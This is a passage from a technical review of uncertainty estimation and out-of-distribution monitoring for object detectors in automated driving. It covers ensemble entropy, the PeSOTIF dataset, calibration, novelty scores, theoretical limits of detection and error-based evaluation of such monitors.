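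Before developers can calculate either, they have to decide which boxes belong to the same object. Peng and colleagues start with a separate cluster for each box from the first network. A box from the next network joins a cluster if it overlaps closely enough and has the same most probable class, and each cluster accepts at most one box per network. A box that joins no cluster starts a new one. Their overlap threshold is a strict 0.95. If two networks place identical boxes 50 pixels wide around the same pedestrian, one two pixels further left than the other, the overlap is 48/52, or 0.92, and the boxes go into separate clusters.

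Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, match boxes from four lidar networks and keep a car only if at least three networks detect it. Their spatial measure is one minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes. Their existence measure is one minus the average confidence, counting a network that produces no box as zero. If three networks detect a car with a confidence of 0.9 each and the fourth misses it, the existence measure is 1 − 2.7/4, or about 0.33.

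That is a sensible way to let a partial miss raise the uncertainty, but it works only if enough of the networks detect the car. Patel and Jung's procedure also starts every cluster from a box predicted by the first network, so it drops any car that this network misses, even if the other three detect it. After the vote, the boxes matched 86% of the annotated cars in KITTI, a German driving dataset, and 40% in the larger nuScenes dataset, for which the networks had completed only about half of the usual training. The procedure gives no uncertainty estimate for the remaining cars.

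If every network misses an object, no matching rule helps, because there is no box to attach an uncertainty to. A network that labels every pixel still gives probabilities for the place where a missed pedestrian stands, but it may assign a high probability to "road".

### SOTIF entropy

Peng and colleagues apply ensemble uncertainty directly to SOTIF. They run five copies of YOLOv5, a detector from the same family as SMIRK's, trained with different random seeds, and calculate a "SOTIF entropy" for each cluster of boxes. YOLOv5 estimates a separate yes-or-no probability for each of its 11 classes. Let *p*_c be the average probability of class *c* over the networks. The entropy is

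*E* = −Σ_c [*p*_c log *p*_c + (1 − *p*_c) log(1 − *p*_c)].

They then raise it if some networks missed the object:

*E** = *E* × (1 + *f* × (*T* − *d*)),

where *T* = 5 is the number of networks, *d* is the number that detected the object, and the penalty factor *f* is 0.1.

Suppose the average probabilities are 0.6 for "person", 0.4 for "traffic cone" and zero for everything else. With natural logarithms, *E* is 1.35. *E** is also 1.35 if all five networks detected the object, but 1.75 if only two did. Peng and colleagues treat values up to 1.2 as low, values up to 1.6 as medium and higher values as high, so the three misses raise the uncertainty from medium to high.

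The measure they describe as epistemic uncertainty is the total entropy of the five networks' averaged prediction, so it also rises when all five predictions for an object are equally uncertain.

The penalty for missed objects is a bigger problem because it multiplies the entropy instead of adding to it. If one of the five networks reports a person with a probability of 0.99 and the other four detect nothing, the entropy of that one report is 0.06, and the maximum penalty raises it to 0.08. Even if the four misses count as probabilities of zero in the average, the result is only 0.70, so the person still counts as a low-uncertainty object.

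The planner surrounds each object with a zone that the car's path should avoid, and it uses the three entropy levels to set the zone's size. At low entropy, the size depends on the reported class. The zone is 15 metres long and 1.5 metres wide for a person, and 8 metres long and 0.5 metres wide for a traffic cone. At medium entropy, the planner treats every object as a person, and at high entropy it adds a further 8 metres in length and 1 metre in width.

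Peng and colleagues tested this on a road sweeper whose striped uniform resembles a traffic cone, particularly when the sweeper squats or sits. They filmed such scenes and fed the detections to a simulated car travelling at 15 metres a second, with the planner running on real hardware. In one case the detector classified the sweeper first as a cone and later as a person, with high entropy throughout. A planner that used only the class did not swerve and drove close past the sweeper, while the planner that also used entropy completed the evasive manoeuvre. When the detector correctly classified the sweeper as a person and entropy was low, both planners behaved alike.

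The system also supports the third premise. After Peng and colleagues rewrote it for speed, the ensemble processed live camera images at about 30 frames a second on one Nvidia RTX 2070 Super graphics card. At 15 metres a second, the car moves about half a metre between frames. But the ensemble used a small version of YOLOv5, and five copies of a large network would need much more computing power.

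### What the PeSOTIF dataset tests

The same research group built PeSOTIF, a collection of difficult traffic images for testing this kind of warning. Its first release has 1,126 frames from the group's own experiments, accident videos and existing datasets. One part covers rain, snow, airborne particles and difficult light, both natural and artificial. The other covers unusual objects, such as overturned cars and people lying on the ground. Experienced drivers labelled the objects and marked as "key" those that the conditions make hard to recognise. Each frame has on average 2.27 key objects and 2.47 normal ones.

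With a warning threshold of 1.0, SOTIF entropy flagged 90.0% of the objects that deserved a warning, and 10.8% of all warnings were unnecessary. With a threshold of 1.2, it flagged only 53.7% of those objects, and 9.4% of warnings were unnecessary. Peng and colleagues cite the figures for 1.0, but their planner leaves its normal behaviour only above 1.2. They may have avoided the lower threshold because entropy can exceed it even when the networks are right. In one frame of the road-sweeper video, all five networks correctly reported a person, yet the entropy was 1.08.

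The 90% presumably also leaves out objects that no network finds, since these have no entropy. On PeSOTIF, the ensemble's recall (the share of labelled objects it found) was 28.7% when averaged over the classes, compared with 27.6% for a single network. The five networks seem to have mostly missed the same objects, because otherwise combining their boxes should have raised recall by far more than one percentage point. The figures exclude animals and fallen rocks, because the 11 labelled classes include only road users, signs, traffic lights and cones.

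Almost half of the objects in PeSOTIF are key objects, so the share of unnecessary warnings is lower than it would be on an ordinary road. If key objects are the ones that should trigger a warning, the published rates imply that roughly 10% of the normal objects also triggered one. On a road where one object in a hundred is a key object, 1,000 objects would then produce about 9 justified warnings and 99 unnecessary ones.

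People also chose these images because they knew such conditions cause trouble. Under ISO 21448, most of the scenarios were therefore known, even if they were unfamiliar to the networks. Researchers can use PeSOTIF to test whether entropy rises in difficult conditions, but not to estimate how many unforeseen hazards entropy would detect.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reused PeSOTIF to test ten general-purpose models that process images and text. The best, Google's Gemini 3, exceeded YOLOv5's recall by more than 25% without training for the task, but YOLOv5 had the highest average precision on artificially degraded images. The study did not test uncertainty estimates, but its results show that many objects YOLOv5 misses are visible in the images. A second model with different training may therefore reveal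 misses that five similar networks share, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using such models to check a conventional detector.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. The class scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so once an input has moved far enough in one direction, each score changes linearly with distance. Suppose that at distance *r* from the training data the score is 2*r* for "pedestrian" and *r* for "car". The usual conversion into probabilities gives "pedestrian" 1/(1 + e^−*r*), which is 73% at *r* = 1 and 99.995% at *r* = 10, so the network's confidence rises as the input gets less familiar. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, this happens in almost every direction.

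The theorem describes a limit that no camera image reaches, because pixels have a maximum brightness. An ensemble also has some protection, since its members may assign high confidence to different classes. Confidence also does not always stay high in bad conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a case of rain at night in which confidence rose and then dropped again, and one of heavy rain and partial occlusion in which detection came late. A monitor could use the fluctuation in the first case, but in the second it would have had no confidence value to check until the object was detected. The theorem still means that developers cannot rely on the design of such a network to make its confidence fall with distance from the data.

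### Calibration and thresholds under shift

If a detector is calibrated, 90 out of 100 boxes with a probability of 0.9 contain what it reports. Developers can often calibrate a detector with temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a single number chosen on held-out images. Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. A detector that assigns 0.9 to every box and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't indicate which boxes are wrong.

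Calibration also holds only for data similar to the held-out images. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration worsens as test data depart from the training data, and that ensembles stay better calibrated under this shift than other methods. Arnez and colleagues warn that a calibrated model is no longer calibrated on out-of-distribution inputs.

Patel and Jung examined what this means for a monitor that rejects boxes whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold statistically so that, with 95% confidence, the average share of wrong boxes among those accepted in each frame stayed below a limit. Then they applied the same threshold in other conditions.

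At a limit of 10%, a threshold chosen in clear weather let through 9% wrong boxes in clear weather and 17% in rain. The detector made more errors in rain, and they were spread differently over the frames, but the uncertainty measure was no worse at telling wrong boxes from correct ones. The usual score for this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. It was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the monitor worked equally well in both conditions. The measure itself did deteriorate with distance. On KITTI, the AUROC fell from 0.915 for near cars to 0.845 for far ones, while the share of wrong boxes before rejection rose from 34% to 76%.

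A stricter limit does not solve the problem. At 1%, some thresholds still met the limit in the new condition, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct boxes, so the planner would have lost most of the cars the networks had found. Patel and Jung point out that a missed car can be more dangerous than a wrong box and propose a second limit on missed objects.

These results come from too few independent recordings to confirm or refute any threshold at the 1% limit. Consecutive frames show the same cars and weather, so they are not independent. For each condition, showing that the limit holds takes at least 299 independent recordings to choose the threshold and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain. Collecting several hundred separate recordings of a rare triggering condition would be a large project, and it is impossible for a condition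 that nobody has identified.

### Disagreement in larger networks

As networks get larger, the members of an ensemble tend to disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains how this could happen without any gain in knowledge. If each member is itself the average of many networks, the disagreement between members approaches zero as each average includes more networks, even on inputs where the individual networks disagree strongly.

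Kirsch confirmed this by combining 24 image classifiers into groups of up to twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them shrank and became slightly less useful for telling unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones. He suspects that a wide network also averages over many internal parts. In ensembles of simple networks for handwritten digits, wider layers reduced disagreement on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. He recovered much of the lost disagreement by splitting one wide network into ten different sub-networks. This fits his explanation but, as Kirsch acknowledges, does not prove it.

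*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the decline follows from the arithmetic of the entropy decomposition. Suppose four of five networks are certain that they see a pedestrian and the fifth gives a probability of 0.9. The total entropy is 0.141 bits, of which 0.048, or 34%, counts as epistemic. If the fifth network instead gives 0.99, the epistemic share falls to 22%. Larger networks produce more of these near-certain outputs. In the paper's experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and adding networks to the ensemble raised it again.

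Longer training has a similar effect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* reports an artificial task in which the correct epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) while the estimate from eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training.

A monitor can still work when the scores are smaller, because it only needs unfamiliar images to score higher than familiar ones. In Kirsch's digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from clothing, although their disagreement was smaller. Christensen and colleagues also found that larger networks detected unfamiliar classes better. However, developers can't keep the same threshold when they replace or retrain a network. A threshold of 0.1 that worked for the old ensemble might never trigger an alarm with the new one.

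Ravanbakhsh and colleagues go further and argue that ensembles become more informative as their member models get larger. They divide a model's avoidable error into a part that an ensemble reveals through disagreement and a part that all its members share. In one family of language models, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the disagreement by about 31% and the shared error by about 42%, so disagreement made up a larger fraction of the avoidable error. Nobody knows whether the same holds for camera networks, which are much smaller and do a different task. At any model size, an ensemble's disagreement does not reveal the shared error, which would include the overlooked people crouching beside parked cars.

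## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

More training data can make an ensemble worse at recognising unfamiliar objects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that more familiar data reduce uncertainty about the network's parameters, while an object missing from the data, such as a kangaroo, remains as unfamiliar as before. Novelty scores are an alternative that does not rely on disagreement between networks, as ensembles do. Many need only one pass through the network, which makes it easier to process images as fast as the camera supplies them.

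### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score uses numbers that a classifier already produces. The network gives each class *k* a raw score *f*_k, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*_k = exp(*f*_k) / Σ_c exp(*f*_c).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest *p*_k. A monitor raises an alarm when it is low, on the assumption that a network spreads probability across its classes when an object fits none of them. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score but warned that the probability is misleading if taken at face value. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to beat.

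The energy score also uses the size of the logits:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σ_k exp(*f*_k).

Suppose the logits for "pedestrian" and "background" are 10 and 5 for one image, and 5 and 0 for another. The softmax probability of a pedestrian is 99.3% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energies are −10.0 and −5.0, so the image with the smaller logits counts as less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example, in which a familiar photograph and a photograph of a house number had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

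Ordinary training does not guarantee that familiar images have lower energy than unfamiliar ones, though they tend to in practice. The usual classifier loss depends only on differences between logits, so a network could add 5 to every logit of an unfamiliar image, lowering its energy by 5, without changing the loss. Some classes also have larger logits than others whatever the image shows. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average logits of familiar images before computing the energy.

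### From a feature vector to an alarm

Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers *z* that it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied to deep networks, is the squared distance from *z* to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

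*s*(*x*) = min_c (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c).

Here *μ*_c is the average feature vector of class *c* in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around those averages.

For example, a network might have two features and two classes. The average feature values are (4, 2) for pedestrians and (10, 6) for cyclists. Within each class, the features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Here the formula divides each feature's difference from the class average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.

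| Image | Features | Score against pedestrians | Score against cyclists | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 2) | 1.5² + 0² = 2.25 | 1.5² + 8² = 66.25 | 2.25 |
| B | (4, 4) | 0² + 4² = 16 | 3² + 4² = 25 | 16 |

Image B is more unusual than image A, even though A is farther from the average pedestrian in ordinary distance (3 against 2). Familiar pedestrians often differ from the average by 3 in the first feature, but almost never by 2 in the second.

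To set the threshold, the developers take 1,000 familiar images that they kept out of training, run them through the network and sort the scores. If they accept false alarms on 5% of familiar images, they use the 950th score, say 6.2, as the threshold. Image B then triggers an alarm and image A does not. The developers need no unfamiliar images for this, but without them they don't know what share of unfamiliar images the monitor will catch. A 5% false alarm rate is far too high for a car. At 30 frames a second, it means 1.5 false alarms a second on average, probably in bursts, since neighbouring frames look alike.

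The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average. If pedestrians by day and by night form two separate clouds, the average lies in the empty space between them, and an image there would count as familiar. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this by measuring the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest feature vector in the training data. However, the car then has to store and search those vectors, which take up about 200 megabytes for 100,000 images with 512 features each, at four bytes per number.

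### Activation patterns and reconstruction errors

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues proposed recording which units in a late layer are active for each training image that the network classifies correctly. With four units, a pedestrian might produce the pattern 1011. While the car drives, the monitor compares the current pattern with those recorded for the predicted class, and raises an alarm if it differs from each of them in more than a set number of units. Forty units have about a trillion possible patterns, so a monitor that required an exact match would raise an alarm for many ordinary images. A monitor that allows too many differences may accept almost any input.

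In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used a related method with a small YOLOv5 detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. They grouped the logits of its correct detections and enclosed each group in a box of permitted values. Logits outside every box trigger an alarm. Like the ensemble measures, this monitor cannot respond to an object that the detector misses altogether.

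Dario and colleagues put a simpler monitor in front of the network. It measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the whole image, and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The monitor works even if the detector reports nothing, and it would catch a badly overexposed image. Reflective strips on a distant pedestrian would barely change these measurements, because they affect few pixels.

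Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, *s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². An autoencoder trained on familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, although a smooth image, such as a wall of fog, may be easy to rebuild even if it is unfamiliar. *PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) compares an image's reconstruction error with the errors on held-out familiar images of each class, and combines the result with the classifier's probabilities.

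### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure, like the prior networks described earlier, adds training pictures that stand in for the unfamiliar. The network learns to classify familiar images as usual and to give all *K* classes equal probability on these outliers. The loss is

*L* = mean over familiar images of [−log *p*_y(*x*)] + *α* × mean over outliers of [−(1/*K*) Σ_k log *p*_k(*x*)],

where *y* is the correct class and *α* sets the weight of the outliers.

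A similar method trains the network to assign low energy to familiar images and high energy to outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the method's ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training images from the chosen outliers. Li and colleagues showed how much the choice of outliers matters. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

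Outlier exposure can also make the network less accurate. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, it improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%. A pedestrian detector trained this way could become better at flagging kangaroos but miss more people in fog.

### Comparing images with words

Vision-language models, trained on captioned images, allow the known classes to be described in words. OpenAI's CLIP converts images and phrases into vectors in the same space, where a photograph of a pedestrian lies close to the phrase "a photo of a pedestrian". In 2022 Ming and colleagues applied the softmax formula to the similarities between an image and the names of the known classes, and treated a low maximum as a sign of novelty. This method needs no further training, but it measures distance from the class names,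 not from the detector's training data. A person in reflective strips still fits the word "pedestrian", so the score may not mark the image as novel even if the detector's training set contained no such person.

In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model to find familiar objects in misleading combinations, such as traffic lights on the back of a lorry. A detector first lists the objects in the scene in words, and the language model then assesses whether any of them could cause the car to make an error. Few of the other scores could detect such combinations. The method depends on the detector listing the relevant object, and a large model may be too slow to run on every frame.

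### AUROC and FPR95

Two common measures for comparing scores both require labelled examples of unfamiliar images. AUROC, applied here to unfamiliar and familiar images instead of wrong and correct boxes, is the share of pairs, one image of each kind, in which the unfamiliar image has the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of familiar images that trigger a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

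Suppose 60 familiar images have a score of 1 and 40 have a score of 5. Of 20 unfamiliar images, 18 have a score of 9 and two have a score of 3. The 18 score higher than all 100 familiar images, and the other two score higher than 60 of them, so the AUROC is high, at (18 × 100 + 2 × 60) / 2,000 = 0.96. But to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, or 19 of the 20, the threshold has to be below 3. All 40 familiar images with a score of 5 then trigger an alarm, and FPR95 is 40%.

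Some authors, including Li and colleagues, use the same abbreviation for the reverse, the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when 95% of the familiar images pass. In the example, a threshold of 5 lets through all the familiar images and two unfamiliar ones, so this version gives 10%. Readers comparing figures from two papers have to check which version each uses.

### No score is best everywhere

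Pohland and Tomlin compared twelve methods on three small sets of images. In the first, the training images showed an uninhabited moon and the unfamiliar images showed an inhabited one. In the second, the training images showed German speed-limit signs of 30 km/h and above, and the unfamiliar sign was 20 km/h. In the third, the training images showed a park's forest and grass, and the unfamiliar images showed its pavilion. The table gives the AUROC and, after the slash, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, both for separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones.

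| Score | Moon | Speed signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 / 100% | 0.94 / 18% | 0.69 / 100% |
| Energy | 0.75 / 100% | 0.94 / 18% | 0.67 / 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.81 / 58% | 0.78 / 67% | 0.96 / 27% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.87 / 37% | 0.83 / 45% | 0.97 / 10% |
| PaRCE | 0.99 / 8% | 0.94 / 18% | 0.98 / 3% |

The output scores did better than the distance scores on the signs but worse in the park. A likely reason is that a "20" sign shares most of its features with a "30" but splits the network's output between the speed limits it was trained on, whereas a pavilion has distinct features. PaRCE did well on all three sets, but its developers chose those sets. Energy had no advantage over softmax.

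Computing time also matters for the third premise. On the signs, softmax and energy took at most 0.0002 seconds, PaRCE 0.09, the nearest-neighbour search 0.33 and the Mahalanobis score 0.89. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 0.033 seconds per frame. The slow methods were run with a general software library and could probably be made much faster, so these results do not rule out using distance scores in a car.

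Li and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the second premise. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found that, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, scores based on logits also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. These scores are also poor at separating novelty from ambiguity. Familiar images that showed several objects had high uncertainty, and the AUROC for distinguishing them from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

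Feature distances fail when the network's features describe a new object poorly. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Larger networks with more varied training data reduce the problem slowly. To estimate how well any score based on a network's features could do, Li and colleagues gave a linear classifier the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real monitor would have both. Even with the largest network, pretrained on images from across the web, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes, though a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better. They also found that using only the most informative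 features improved the Mahalanobis score by over ten percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made the score worse for others.

### When foreign images look more probable

A more direct approach is to estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of the training images with a generative model and use −log *p*(*x*) as the novelty score. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower value means a more probable image. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the model assigned a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood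 of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture.

The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets, and averaging five models did not help. It did not happen when a model trained on house numbers received CIFAR-10 pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, and so lie inside the region that CIFAR-10 covers. Reducing contrast by moving all pixel values towards grey raised the likelihood of any picture. Fog also reduces contrast, so a monitor of this kind might rate a foggy street as more familiar than a clear one, although Nalisnick and colleagues did not test this.

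*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) argues that the most probable inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every sequence that occurs has around 75 heads. On this view, the model's density estimates may be correct, and a monitor should raise an alarm for inputs that are too probable as well as too improbable.

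Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with unlimited samples, so its true probability is zero and the model is wrong. A tiny error can make a foreign image more probable than a familiar one. Suppose there are a million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 foreign ones, and the model spreads 1% of the total probability equally over the foreign ones. Each foreign image then has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than each familiar one, yet the model would generate a familiar image 99% of the time.

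Their account seems more plausible for house numbers, but it does not mean that a perfect density model would solve the problem on the road. Such a model may not give the best score if familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Li and colleagues give an example with one feature, where familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model scores novelty by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Using the feature's value as the score gives 0.92, because unfamiliar values tend to be higher. The best score is the ratio of the two densities, which requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs are like.

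Several methods are meant to supply that knowledge. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021) describes two of them. Ren and colleagues correct the likelihood for background statistics, and Serrà and colleagues correct it for the complexity of the image. Both methods make assumptions about the unfamiliar images and work best when those assumptions are right.

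### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that such assumptions are needed in general. Let *P* be the distribution of familiar images and *s* any score that depends on one image at a time. Then some other distribution *Q* produces exactly the same distribution of scores as *P*. At every threshold, the monitor raises alarms at the same rate on familiar images as on images from *Q*, so its AUROC is 0.5. The proof requires only that images with the same score are not all identical, and it holds even if the developers know *P* perfectly.

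This is because a score reduces an image to one number and loses everything else about it. If the score is brightness, a flooded street triggers no more alarms than a dry one of the same brightness. More complicated scores all have blind spots too, though less obvious ones.

The theorem rules out a monitor that detects everything unusual. This limit is less serious than it sounds, because *Q* can consist entirely of familiar images in unusual proportions, none of which warrants an alarm. But developers have to state which unfamiliar inputs the monitor should detect and test it on those, which is awkward when its purpose is to catch inputs nobody foresaw.

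### When detection is learnable

The remaining question is which assumptions would be enough. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, defines detection as learnable if some training method, given only familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the best detector of its type as the number of examples grows. The method must do this for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

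If all pairs of training and out-of-distribution distributions are permitted, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial type of detector, because the two distributions may overlap and nobody can tell which one an image came from if both produce it. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is learnable for common neural-network detectors only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but even at 640 by 480 pixels there are about 10 to the power of 2.2 million possible colour images, so the guarantee has no practical value.

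*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the required number of examples depend on the distribution. Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection still isn't learnable in general, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples. It becomes learnable if a known minimum gap separates the two kinds of input, or if they don't overlap and the density of one of them varies smoothly.

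The method accepts an input only if no permitted unfamiliar distribution could have produced it. If unfamiliar inputs are always at least a distance *g* from the familiar region, the method can accept any input closer than *g* to a training example and raise an alarm for the rest, which makes it a nearest-neighbour monitor. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. However, filling that region can take a very long time. If it is ten times as wide as *g* in each of only ten dimensions, filling it takes at least about four billion examples.

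| Assumption | Result | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images may follow any distribution | Every score is useless against some of them | A monitor meant to detect "anything unusual" |
| Familiar and unfamiliar images overlap | No detector is free of errors | A sign that is rare in training but common abroad |
| They do not overlap, with no other restriction | Not learnable in general | A new object that may look arbitrarily similar to a known one |
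| A known minimum gap separates them | Learnable with enough familiar examples | A kangaroo, if the features separate it from people |

The theorems therefore don't rule out monitors that detect clearly different objects, provided the gap between those objects and the training data still exists in the features that the score uses. It may not, since Li and colleagues' network produced similar features for some dogs and cats. And nobody can measure the gap in advance for an object that nobody has thought of.

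The prospects for detection are worse when familiar things change gradually. Fog thickens little by little, and coats range from plain ones to ones covered in reflective strips, with a small logo, one strip or two strips in between. No gap separates the familiar versions from the unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues describe the theory of such close cases as an open question, so only tests can show whether a monitor works on them.

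## Whether unfamiliar inputs and dangerous errors coincide

The fourth premise of the argument for monitors is that high novelty scores coincide with dangerous errors. If the pedestrian detector made most of its dangerous errors on familiar images, even a monitor that recognised every unfamiliar image would do little good. Benchmarks for novelty scores mostly do not test this premise, because they measure how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, not whether the network's output was right.

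### Novelty and error in one table

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 images, of which 200 are unlike its training data. It makes a dangerous error on 20% of the unfamiliar images and on 0.5% of the familiar ones.

| | Correct output | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 9,751 | 49 |
| Unfamiliar image | 160 | 40 |

A perfect novelty monitor raises an alarm on all 200 unfamiliar images and no others, so its AUROC for novelty is 1. Its AUROC for separating errors from correct outputs is only 0.72, because it misses 49 of the 89 errors and four out of five of its alarms are for correct outputs. In this example, an error is 40 times as likely on an unfamiliar image as on a familiar one, but familiar images are so much more common that they account for more than half of the errors.

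Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude that researchers should judge monitors by errors instead of novelty. They define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs that it handles correctly,

*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. A good monitor rejects whatever is out of model scope. The scope belongs to one particular network, so retraining can change which images the monitor should reject, even if the outside world stays the same.

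This definition also removes the need to decide where "out of distribution" begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step marks an obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, but at every step one can identify which photographs the network got wrong.

They then simulated a perfect novelty monitor. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could have it reject exactly those. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine unfamiliar sets, of which three contained new classes, three had changes such as blur, and three contained deliberate attacks on the network. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. With new classes, where the monitor should do best, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median scenario. Under blur and similar changes,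 it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The figure of 7% depends heavily on the share of images that come from new classes. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy classifies 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 630 errors on the familiar images, and all its answers on the new classes are wrong by definition, so the perfect novelty monitor misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. With only 100 images of new classes, the monitor misses 630 of 730, or 86%. Unfamiliar objects are rare on most roads, so a test with equal numbers of each kind greatly overstates how useful novelty detection would be there.

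Judging monitors by the errors they catch can also change which one looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the one that caught the most errors did not stand out when they scored the same monitors on detecting novelty. They also raised the share of errors one monitor caught from 75% to 77% by removing the misclassified images from the data that defined "normal" for it. The share of its alarms that were justified did not change. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, uses the same error-based definition.

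None of this provides a new way to detect errors. Researchers can count errors in a test because they have labels, but a car on the road has no true answer to compare with, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. Its monitor still has to infer errors from indirect signs, such as novelty.

### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

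A network with a monitor that can reject its outputs performs selective prediction, so it answers only when a score meets a threshold. Coverage is the share of images that the monitor accepts, and risk is the share of errors among the accepted images. Tightening the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good at identifying errors, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

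Here is an invented curve for a detector that makes 200 errors on 10,000 images.

| Coverage | Accepted images | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 63 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 24 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would leave the risk at about 2% throughout.

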